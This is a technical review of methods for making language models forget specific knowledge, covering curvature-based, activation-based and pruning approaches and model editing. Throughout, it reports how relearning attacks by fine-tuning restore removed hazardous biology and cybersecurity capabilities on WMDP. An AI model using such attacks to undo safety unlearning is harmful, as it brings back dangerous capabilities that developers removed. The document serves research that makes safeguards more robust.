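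The experiments are small and compare whole layers. In a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, correcting the labels worked best in the layer with the lowest average curvature. A random guess would pick that layer one time in four. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 of the 50,000 labels flipped, updating the selected layer gave 86.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 85.2% for the last layer and 84.0% for fine-tuning the whole network on the remaining data.

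### Using curvature to shape the step

Curvature can instead determine how far each weight moves, regardless of how the trainable weights are chosen. *SIMU* (selective influence machine unlearning; Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) selects neurons with an integrated-gradients score adapted from DEPN and trains the weights connected to them, along with the attention layers. It uses curvature only in the optimiser, Sophia, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running average of its squared gradient and caps the result. Both averages are computed from the combined unlearning loss, so the division doesn't specifically protect weights that are important for the retain set.

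On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, SIMU selected 722 of 131,072 neurons. Compared with the same second-order training on all neurons, the resulting model answered more retained questions exactly (78% against 72%) but also more of those it should have forgotten (20% against 10%). The overall scores were practically equal, at 0.796. With OLMo 1B, SIMU selected 90% of the neurons, and the overall score rose from 0.824 to 0.844. On LUME, a benchmark that also includes personal details and real documents, SIMU did better with both models. In another test with OLMo, however, including neurons that the retain set also used gave slightly better results than excluding them. Agarwal and colleagues did not test relearning.

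The full method of Huang and colleagues uses retain curvature to shape the step without computing it. It takes one forgetting step and several ordinary training steps on the retain set, then moves the original weights part of the way to the result. The retain steps quickly undo the forgetting step's changes in directions of high retain curvature but largely preserve those in flat directions. With a learning rate of 0.5, for example, five retain steps leave 3% of a change where the curvature is 1 and 98% where it is 0.01. Replacing joint training on the forget and retain sets with this procedure reduced the average gap to a retrained model from 3.20 to 2.00 points on CIFAR-10 and from 6.62 to 5.83 on TinyImageNet. Their main experiments do not include relearning.

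Gauss-Newton unlearning computes the curvature explicitly. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, look for the step $\delta$ that raises the forget loss most for a fixed change in the model's predictions on the retain set. For small steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retain set is about $\frac12\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a form of the Fisher information that includes the interactions between weights. The best step is then

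$$\delta \propto G^{-1}g^f,$$

where $g^f$ is the forget gradient. If two weights both have a forget gradient of 1 but retain curvatures of 4 and 0.25, with no interaction, the step moves the second 16 times as far as the first. For the same change in retained predictions, this raises the forget loss about 2.1 times as much as a plain gradient step does.

McKinney and colleagues approximate $G$ with K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and assumes that input activations and output gradients are independent. This requires only two small matrices per layer, $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $S=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$, computed on retained text with labels drawn from the model's predictions. Each token's contribution to the update changes from $g_t a_t^{\top}$ to $(S^{-1}g_t)(A^{-1}a_t)^{\top}$, which shrinks the update more along directions that vary more on retained text. On TOFU, a model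 with about one billion weights forgot much more with K-FAC than with a diagonal approximation for the same change in retained predictions. The model could also forget well with the diagonal approximation, but only with much more damage.

For WMDP, they replace the usual loss with a margin, the gap between the correct token's raw score and the combined score of all other tokens. The margin's derivative with respect to the correct token's score always has size 1, which avoids the vanishing gradient. Eight steps on Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, the average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU. Because forgetting was about equal, the lower divergence is good evidence that this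 method is less disruptive. But the damage near the forget set was still severe. The model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a host cell.

Despite this precision, the forgetting did not last. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps with eight sequences per step, and nearly all of the biology performance returned. Training on Wikipedia text alone was enough to restore models unlearned with RMU. The Gauss-Newton model resisted training on Wikipedia text better, but not training on harmless biology papers or part of the forget set. This makes sense given the method, because training on Wikipedia text produces little gradient along directions that are flat for that text, while training on related papers produces gradients along them.

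They also found that re-adding the stored unlearning update to the weights after fine-tuning restored some of the forgetting, more than with the other methods they tested. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could use this, but it does not help once attackers have the weights.

### Taking the gradient at the worst nearby point

Sharpness-aware unlearning uses the curvature of the forget term instead of the retain loss. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat the attacker as someone who may move the weights by a distance of up to $\rho$. They minimise

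$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

where $\ell_f$ is the forget term, such as the NPO loss, and $\ell_r$ the retain loss. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget term at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ along this gradient, which is approximately the small change that undoes the most forgetting.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget term again at this point.
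4. Return to the original weights and update them using the new gradient plus $\lambda$ times the retain gradient.

The technique adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for helping models perform well on new data. To first order, it replaces the forget term $\ell_f(\theta)$ with $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$. With $\rho=0.01$, two models with a forget term of 1.0 but gradient norms of 2 and 20 score 1.02 and 1.20, so training favours the first, whose forgetting is harder to undo. Curvature enters through the gradient of the added penalty, which is $\rho$ times the Hessian of $\ell_f$ multiplied by the normalised gradient of $\ell_f$.

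Fan and colleagues ran their main test on Zephyr 7B with the WMDP biology questions. They attacked each unlearned model by training it on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set for one pass, or on 20 examples for up to three passes, and averaged each result over five random selections. Before unlearning, the model answers about 64% of the biology questions correctly and scores about 58% on MMLU.

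| Method | MMLU | Biology before attack | After 20 examples | After 40 | After 60 | After 20, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

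SAM helped in every attack and changed MMLU by at most three points. Its advantage with NPO shrank from 13 points after 20 examples to 8 after 60, so it seems to slow relearning more than prevent it. The larger gains came from models that had already lost 12 to 16 points on MMLU. RMU kept its MMLU score but gained only 3 to 5 points of robustness, so these results don't show that SAM would help much under a strict limit on disruption.

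Other ways of smoothing the loss also worked, but less well. Averaging the weights over the course of unlearning did almost as well as SAM after one pass over 20 examples (31% accuracy) but not after three (57%). Averaging the loss over random changes to the weights gave 35% after one pass and 58% after three. On a benchmark of Harry Potter text, the attacked model's verbatim memorisation score was 58 with SAM and 68 without it, compared with nearly 100 before unlearning.

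The results are sensitive to the choice of $\rho$. In the Harry Potter test, 0.001 gave mixed results, and 0.1 reduced knowledge of the retain set from 35 to 24. Even 0.01 is much smaller than the distance a real attack can move the weights. In the attack by McKinney and colleagues, the first step alone could move the model's 7 billion weights by a total distance of roughly 0.8. The mathematical argument therefore doesn't cover such attacks, and the case for SAM depends on the experiments.

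Which layers the method perturbs also matters. RMU updates only layers 5 to 7, while an attacker can change all 32. When Fan and colleagues applied the temporary move in step 2 to layers 1 to 7 but still updated only layers 5 to 7, the model resisted relearning better than when they perturbed only the updated layers.

There is some evidence that using the curvature of the forget term to shape the step can make unlearning more robust. The retain curvature in Gauss-Newton unlearning clearly reduced disruption but gave little protection against relearning. There is no comparable evidence for using curvature to choose weights, because the main experiments on those methods don't include relearning attacks.

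### Memory and compute

Diagonal methods need one extra number per weight for each set of examples. Selective synaptic dampening took about two minutes on a network of 11 million weights, including loading and testing, and about eleven minutes on one of 85 million weights. Computing the Fisher information of the full training set was 84% of the method's own computation, but later deletion requests can reuse the result. SIMU estimates curvature from gradients it already computes, which takes almost no extra computation, but finding the neurons to change takes extra passes over the forget set.

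SAM adds one forget gradient to each step, which increases the computation per step by about half if the forget and retain batches are the same size. It doesn't need to compute or store a Hessian.

K-FAC needs more memory. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. K-FAC stores 17 million, about four times the layer's own 4 million weights. McKinney and colleagues ran their WMDP experiment on a single H100, a high-end data-centre processor, by changing only four layers. They needed two H100s for TOFU with a 7-billion-weight model. In their TOFU timing test, fitting the most accurate version of the approximation took about as long as retraining on the fine-tuning data. Plain K-FAC was faster with little loss of quality. Once they had the curvature and the forget gradient, they could try different step sizes with almost no extra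 computation.

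## Can activations find the weights without a gradient?

An activation is the number that a unit of the network outputs for a given input. A single forward pass, which is how the network computes a prediction, produces all of them. A weight's gradient is computed by multiplying input activations by output gradients, so activations supply one of the two factors. Some methods use only this factor, and delete or weaken units that are active on the forget set but mostly inactive on the retain set. This avoids backpropagation. Unlike the forget gradient, activations also do not vanish on text that the model has memorised well. However, a very active unit can still have little effect on the answer.

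### Pruning neurons by their activity

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed this idea into a method called selective pruning. They noticed that most neurons output values near zero most of the time, so they measure a neuron's importance to a dataset by how far its activations stray from zero. Of the four measures they tried, the mean absolute activation was the most reliable. The score of neuron $n$ is then

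$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_f,n)}{I(D_r,n)+\epsilon},\qquad I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|,$$

where $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. A neuron that averages 0.6 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set scores about 6. One that averages 3.0 and 2.0 scores only 1.5, although deleting it might do more damage to both.

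The method deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting all their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. It then measures the activations again and repeats the process, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

Pochinkov and Schoots used this to remove programming ability while keeping performance on general text. In OPT, an open language model with 6.7 billion weights, a 35% drop in accuracy on code came with a 5% drop on general text, and an 80% drop on code came with a 20% drop on general text. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder. In most models, deleting neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, was more selective than deleting neurons in the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The exception was Pythia, which was trained without dropout, a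 technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons specialise, but the models also differ in other ways.

The ratio also doesn't show which neurons the whole model depends on. In Llama 2 7B, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward and attention neurons stopped the model from producing toxic comments and barely changed its MMLU score. Deleting another 0.5% reduced the MMLU score to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000. The experiment did not include a relearning test, which was considered too resource-intensive.

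*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) also drops the retain set. To remove a class from a small image classifier, it averages the activation of each channel in the last block over the forget images, weakens the weights into and out of the most active channels, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. With only five images of a CIFAR-10 class, the result was 0.21 points from a retrained model, compared with 90 points for selective synaptic dampening, the Fisher-based method.

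On a vision transformer, however, selecting neurons by activation alone left the model's ability to recognize the class almost intact. Muizz and colleagues had to multiply each neuron's activation by how strongly its outgoing weights raise the class's score. This requires no backward pass, but it approximates the derivative that a backward pass would compute, so it restores part of what activation alone leaves out of the gradient.

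They also found that blocking the class at the output came as close to the retrained model as any unlearning method did. No method they tested, including their own, removed the class from the features passed to the final layer.

### Models relearn pruned concepts in other neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether the effect of deleting neurons lasts. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and deleted the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes of retraining, it recovered to 0.915.

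The concept came back in different places. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons strongly associated with place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and an earlier layer had the largest, at 20%. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Deleting the most active neurons isn't enough, perhaps because the remaining ones already represent something similar.

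The attack was strong, though. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the full labelled dataset, including place names, so it could have learned the task again from the labels. They did not train, for comparison, a model that had never learned the task, so the experiment does not show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the task anew.

Their results for DistilGPT2, another small model, also cast doubt on the ranking. Deleting the chosen half of its neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 0.219. Lo and colleagues point out that the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, but random pruning had also lowered its score further. In this model, the neurons most associated with place names seem to have mattered less to the task than an average neuron.

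### Scoring single weights

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, extend selective pruning from neurons to single weights and test relearning directly. Each weight $W_{ij}$ in a layer connects input channel $j$ to output $i$. They record how strongly channel $j$ is active on forget text, $x^f_j$, and on retained text, $x^r_j$, and give each weight two scores:

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon}.$$

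A weight with a high $\mathcal{F}$ is forget-critical, and one with a high $\mathcal{R}$ is retain-critical. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), ranks the weights that feed each output and combines the ranks:

$$S_{ij}=r(\mathcal{F}_{ij})-\beta\,r(\mathcal{R}_{ij})+\lambda\,r(|W_{ij}|).$$

Here $r$ is the weight's rank among those that feed the same output, and the largest value gets the highest rank. FRP then sets the weights with the highest $S$ to zero, typically 3% of those in the feed-forward layers. For an output with three incoming weights and $\beta=\lambda=0.05$, the calculation looks like this:

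| Weight size | Activity on forget text | Activity on retained text | $\mathcal{F}$ | $\mathcal{R}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.95 |

FRP would delete the first weight, even though it is the smallest. The last term of the formula favours larger weights, so that the deletions have a noticeable effect.

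The ranking was essential. When Chen and colleagues pruned the same 3% by the raw value of $\mathcal{F}$, the model's performance on retained material fell to zero. They explain that the highest raw scores went to large weights that were also important for the retain set.

They use the same two scores to predict whether any unlearning method's changes will last, without running an attack. If $D$ is the list of squared weight changes, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) is

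$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D).$$

FRAG is high when the changes fall on forget-critical weights and avoid retain-critical ones. Without the retain term, random damage would score well. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every feed-forward weight of a 14-billion-weight model, the changes had a cosine of 0.38 with the forget-critical scores $\mathcal{F}$, higher than FRP's 0.22. But their cosine with the retain-critical scores $\mathcal{R}$ was nearly the same, so the noise had a FRAG of only 0.004, compared with 0.092 for FRP. FRP's figures imply that its changes still had a cosine of about 0.13 with $\mathcal{R}$.

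### Why edits on silent channels might last

The case for these scores comes from the gradient that fine-tuning uses to update $W_{ij}$, which is $\sum_t g_{t,i}\,a_{t,j}$. If channel $j$ is inactive on all retained text, then $a_{t,j}=0$ for every token and the gradient is exactly zero. An attacker who fine-tunes only on the retain set therefore cannot restore a deleted weight on that channel.

An attacker who has some of the forget text can train the weight, because that text makes the channel active again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the argument holds only for small changes. Fine-tuning may change earlier layers so that a silent channel becomes active on retained text too.

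FRP selects channels by ratio, so it can choose one that is 30 times more active on forget text but may still be slightly active on retained text. Plain gradient descent would move the weights on such a channel slowly. But the attacks used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as far per step as any other. The argument therefore requires channels to be almost completely silent on retained text.

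### How much knowledge comes back

Chen and colleagues tested this on TOFU with a Llama model of about one billion weights. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for one pass on the retain set, the forget set or both. The table shows four methods with similar utility, a score from 0 to 1 that combines nine measures of retained performance. The last four columns show how much extraction strength rose after each attack, averaged over three sizes of forget set.

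| Method | Utility before attack | Extraction strength before | Retain set | Forget set | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRP | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| Selective pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.205 | 0.122 |
| GradDiff | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.318 | 0.198 |

FRP had the smallest rise in every attack, and its average rise was less than half that of NPO. But all four methods did a lot of damage compared with a model trained without the forget set, which had a utility of 0.596. The damage was also matched across the methods only before the attack. Fine-tuning brought the NPO and GradDiff models back to an average utility of 0.58 to 0.60, while the two pruned models stayed near 0.52. Some of the knowledge may therefore have failed to return because of general damage that the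 attack did not repair.

FRP's results were less favourable on a larger model with three billion weights, where it kept a utility of 0.555, compared with 0.663 for NPO. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, extraction strength rose by 0.034 for FRP and 0.026 for NPO, so FRP had no advantage against the attack that the silent-channel argument covers best. FRP did better when the attacker used both sets, with a rise of 0.102 compared with 0.198 for NPO.

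Longer attacks brought back most of the knowledge. After ten passes over both sets, the smaller model's extraction strength was 0.752 with FRP and 0.820 with NPO, while a model that had never been trained on the forget set reached 0.365. So FRP slowed relearning, but much of the information was still in the model. Like other robustness results on TOFU, these may be too optimistic.

For the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, and attacked it only with retained data:

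| Method | WMDP accuracy before attack | After attack | MMLU before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| Selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% | 70.7% |
| GradDiff | 24.5% | 27.5% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

FRP's forgetting persisted after the attack, but the method lowered the MMLU score by 12 points and left accuracy on the targeted knowledge well above the 25% expected from guessing. Selective pruning's forgetting also persisted, and it did much less damage, though it had removed less to begin with.

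The GradDiff result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Chen and colleagues, who mark this run as degenerate and exclude it from their ranking. GradDiff forgot far more than FRP, and its MMLU score was higher than FRP's before the attack and only 1.4 points lower after it. Accuracy at the level of guessing may mean the model had stopped answering these questions sensibly, but its MMLU scores do not show a general collapse. The attacker was not given any cybersecurity text in any of these WMDP tests.

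### Is it distance that makes forgetting last?

Siddiqui and colleagues have a different explanation, based on experiments with image classifiers. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights, $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2$, and found that methods which moved the weights farther generally resisted relearning better. Methods such as random relabelling barely moved the weights, and fine-tuning easily reversed the unlearning.

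They then designed two methods to increase the distance from the original weights. The first adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. After a retain-only attack, the resulting model's accuracy on forgotten images rose only from 46% to 59%, while models unlearned with several standard methods returned to nearly 100%. The second adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Both reduced accuracy on new images, and in general the most robust methods had the lowest test accuracy. The second method lost its robustness when they reused its settings on a larger network.

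This evidence is stronger than a correlation because the distance was produced deliberately. But the noise also damages everything the network has stored, and the training that follows rebuilds only what the retain set supports. Without that training, noise may remove very little. In the Qwen experiment by Chen and colleagues, noise moved the weights about as far as FRP did but lowered WMDP accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

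Results from language models fit the idea that distance from the original weights matters, but they don't isolate its effect. A method for removing toxic behaviour in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) changed the weights much more than NPO did and resisted relearning better. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a randomly initialized model trained to imitate an unlearned one relearned the removed abilities much more slowly. The new model was far from the original weights, but it also never contained the original's knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead attributes robustness to the direction of the changes, because fine-tuning more easily reverses changes along the dominant directions of a model's internal representations.

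Chen and colleagues argue that distance is not enough and that it matters which weights move. They compared both predictors on 30 unlearned models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is -1 when a higher score always goes with less recovery. It was -0.78 for FRAG and -0.36 for distance. Leaving out the FRP models, which FRAG might favour by design, gave -0.74 and -0.10. Scores from activations also predicted recovery better than scores from gradients or curvature. (For choosing what to remove, however, activation-based ablation has lost to backpropagation in a side-by-side test.)

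The gap between the two predictors is less convincing than it looks. The 30 models come from only five methods, three forget-set sizes and two base models. Within a method, a larger forget set usually led to both a larger move and more recovery, which makes distance look worse even if it is informative for comparing methods. When methods are compared on the same base model and forget set, the values in the appendix give an average correlation of about -0.55 for both predictors. The same values reproduce the published correlation for distance on the smaller model, -0.56, but for FRAG they give at best -0.70, while Chen and colleagues report -0.92.

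Comparing the two pruning methods gives a better argument that distance alone does not determine robustness. On the largest TOFU forget set, deleting 5% of the feed-forward weights by selective pruning moved the weights by 120 and left a utility of 0.499. Deleting 1.5% by FRP moved them by 89 and left a utility of 0.483. Extraction strength then rose by 0.144 for selective pruning but only 0.079 for FRP, so FRP was more robust at nearly the same utility, even though it moved the weights less.

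### What pruning leaves unexplained

Pruning also moves weights much farther than training does. In the TOFU comparison at similar utility, the total distance was 81 for FRP and 121 for selective pruning, but under 1 for NPO and GradDiff. The comparison therefore varies both which weights move and how far each one moves.

A rough calculation shows how much the second could matter. In the smaller Llama model, 3% of the feed-forward weights is about 24 million, and deleting them moved the model by 111, so a typical deleted weight was about 0.02 in size. NPO's distance of 0.75, spread over roughly a billion weights, is about 0.00002 per weight. AdamW with the attack's learning rate moves a weight by up to about 0.00001 per step, and one pass over TOFU in batches of 32 takes about 125 steps. The attack could therefore reverse a typical NPO change within a few steps, but one pass could restore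 only about a twentieth of a typical deleted weight, even on a fully active channel.

This may explain why pruning still helped when the attacker had the forget set, and why the advantage shrank over ten passes, which give the attack ten times as many steps. Small changes can be lost even without an attack. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) notes that saving a model in a common 16-bit format can erase changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In its tests, no method was both selective and durable.

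Large changes don't guarantee robustness either. In the three-billion-weight Llama model, selective pruning moved the weights by 192 and NPO by 1.5, and selective pruning also had a far higher FRAG. Yet extraction strength rose by an average of 0.204 after selective pruning and 0.106 after NPO, so both predictors were wrong for this pair. The remaining neurons may have been able to take over, as they did in Lo and colleagues' experiments, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

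Activations can pick out weights whose removal slows relearning, but it is still unclear how much of that robustness comes from the choice of weights and how much from setting them to zero. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to change forget-critical weights and randomly chosen weights by the same amount each, with equal forgetting and utility before the attack. The noise test doesn't do this, because the noise removed almost no knowledge. The comparison between FRP and selective pruning comes closer, but FRP deletes scattered weights while selective pruning deletes whole neurons.

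## Do interpretability methods find better places to edit?

Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour and how. Their main tool is intervention. They change one activation, let the network finish its computation, and see what happens to the answer. Unlike ranking components by activity, this measures a component's effect on the answer directly.

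### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses interventions to find where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
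3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean value of one activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then recompute everything that depends on it.

The activation's indirect effect is the probability of the correct answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.40, nearly half of the 0.85 drop caused by the noise.

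In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the state of layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also found tracing more informative than integrated gradients.

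Using these results to choose weights requires a further step, because tracing scores activations, and each activation depends on weights in all earlier layers. Tracing also shows only that an activation is enough to restore the answer, not that the model needs that activation, since another layer may carry the same fact.

### Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a gradient

Causal tracing needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

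$$\text{effect of restoring } a \approx (a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Here $M$ measures the answer, for example by the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The formula is the same first-order expansion that gradient methods use, applied to activations instead of weights, so a method that localises with attribution patching is also a gradient method.

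Attribution patching has the same problem with functions that level off, though the error can be in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the probability of a secret was $1-e^{-5a}$. Starting from a corrupted activation of 0, where the slope is 5, attribution patching predicts that restoring $a=1$ raises the probability by 5, but the true rise is 0.99. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of the network, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the full state of a layer. He recommends using it to suggest candidates that researchers then check with real interventions.

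Later measurements support this caution. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two scores for connections between components and found that attribution patching explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects in fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Adding the curvature term $\frac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen. In the other, the change was too large for a single second-order step, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2,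 so a few real interventions may correct most of it.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The conclusion that feed-forward layers look up facts fits an older description of what these layers compute. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a layer with input $x$ as

$$\text{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, its incoming weights, and a value $v_i$, its outgoing weights. The better the input matches the key, the more of its value the neuron adds to the output. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The texts often shared a last word in lower layers, and more often shared a topic, such as television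 shows, in upper layers.

This doesn't mean that each fact has its own neuron. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat the layer's second matrix, $W$, as one memory. The key $k$ is now the whole vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value $v=Wk$ is the layer's output, which carries the facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces a fact as follows:

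1. Average the key $k_*$ over several texts that end with the subject.
2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what else it predicts about the subject.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible:

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

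ROME computes the matrix $C=KK^{\top}$ from the keys $K$ of Wikipedia text. Up to a constant, it is the same kind of matrix as $A$ in Gauss-Newton unlearning, and it has the same purpose. Like a gradient step, ROME's update is an outer product of an output change and an input activation. It differs mainly in how ROME computes the two factors.

### AlphaEdit protects other facts by projection

ROME reduces interference with other facts but does not rule it out, and the damage accumulates over many edits. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), keeps the usual procedure of choosing feed-forward layers by causal tracing and changes the update. They collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a projection $P$ onto the directions that these keys do not use, the null space of $K_0$. Then they replace the update $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0=0$,

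$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0,$$

and the layer's outputs for the preserved facts stay the same.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, a preserved fact has the key $(1,0)$, and the fact to edit has the key $(3,1)$. To change the edited fact's output by $r$, the smallest possible update is $r\cdot(0.3,0.1)$, which also changes the preserved fact's output by $0.3r$. The projection allows changes only to the second input. The update becomes $r\cdot(0,1)$, which leaves the preserved fact alone but is about three times as large. (This leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates.)

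After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a set of facts with false replacement answers, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts. The score on related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so the projection prevented much, but far from all, of the damage. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys. It is also approximate, because almost no direction is completely unused, and Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is below 0.01.

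In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same editing scores on the original models, but the advantage was uneven on newer models, and performance declined after about 5,000 edits. They point out that the guarantee also depends on localisation, because editing the wrong layer or token protects the wrong set of keys. Fang and colleagues' main experiments show that projection can limit disruption, but they replace facts and don't test relearning, so they don't show that projection makes forgetting last.

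### Tracing did not predict where edits worked

ROME and its successors work, possibly because causal tracing finds the right layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly through its feed-forward layers. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers, starting from the original model each time. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better in layers where that fact's tracing effect is large.

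Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME raised the probability of the new answer by over 96% of the possible amount in every layer except the last. This left little variation in success for tracing to explain, and the large share explained by the layer probably comes mostly from the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, where success varied more. They tested other goals too, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer and so comes closest to unlearning. Across all of these, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance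 beyond what the layer explained. The experiments cover short factual statements and models with up to 6 billion weights.

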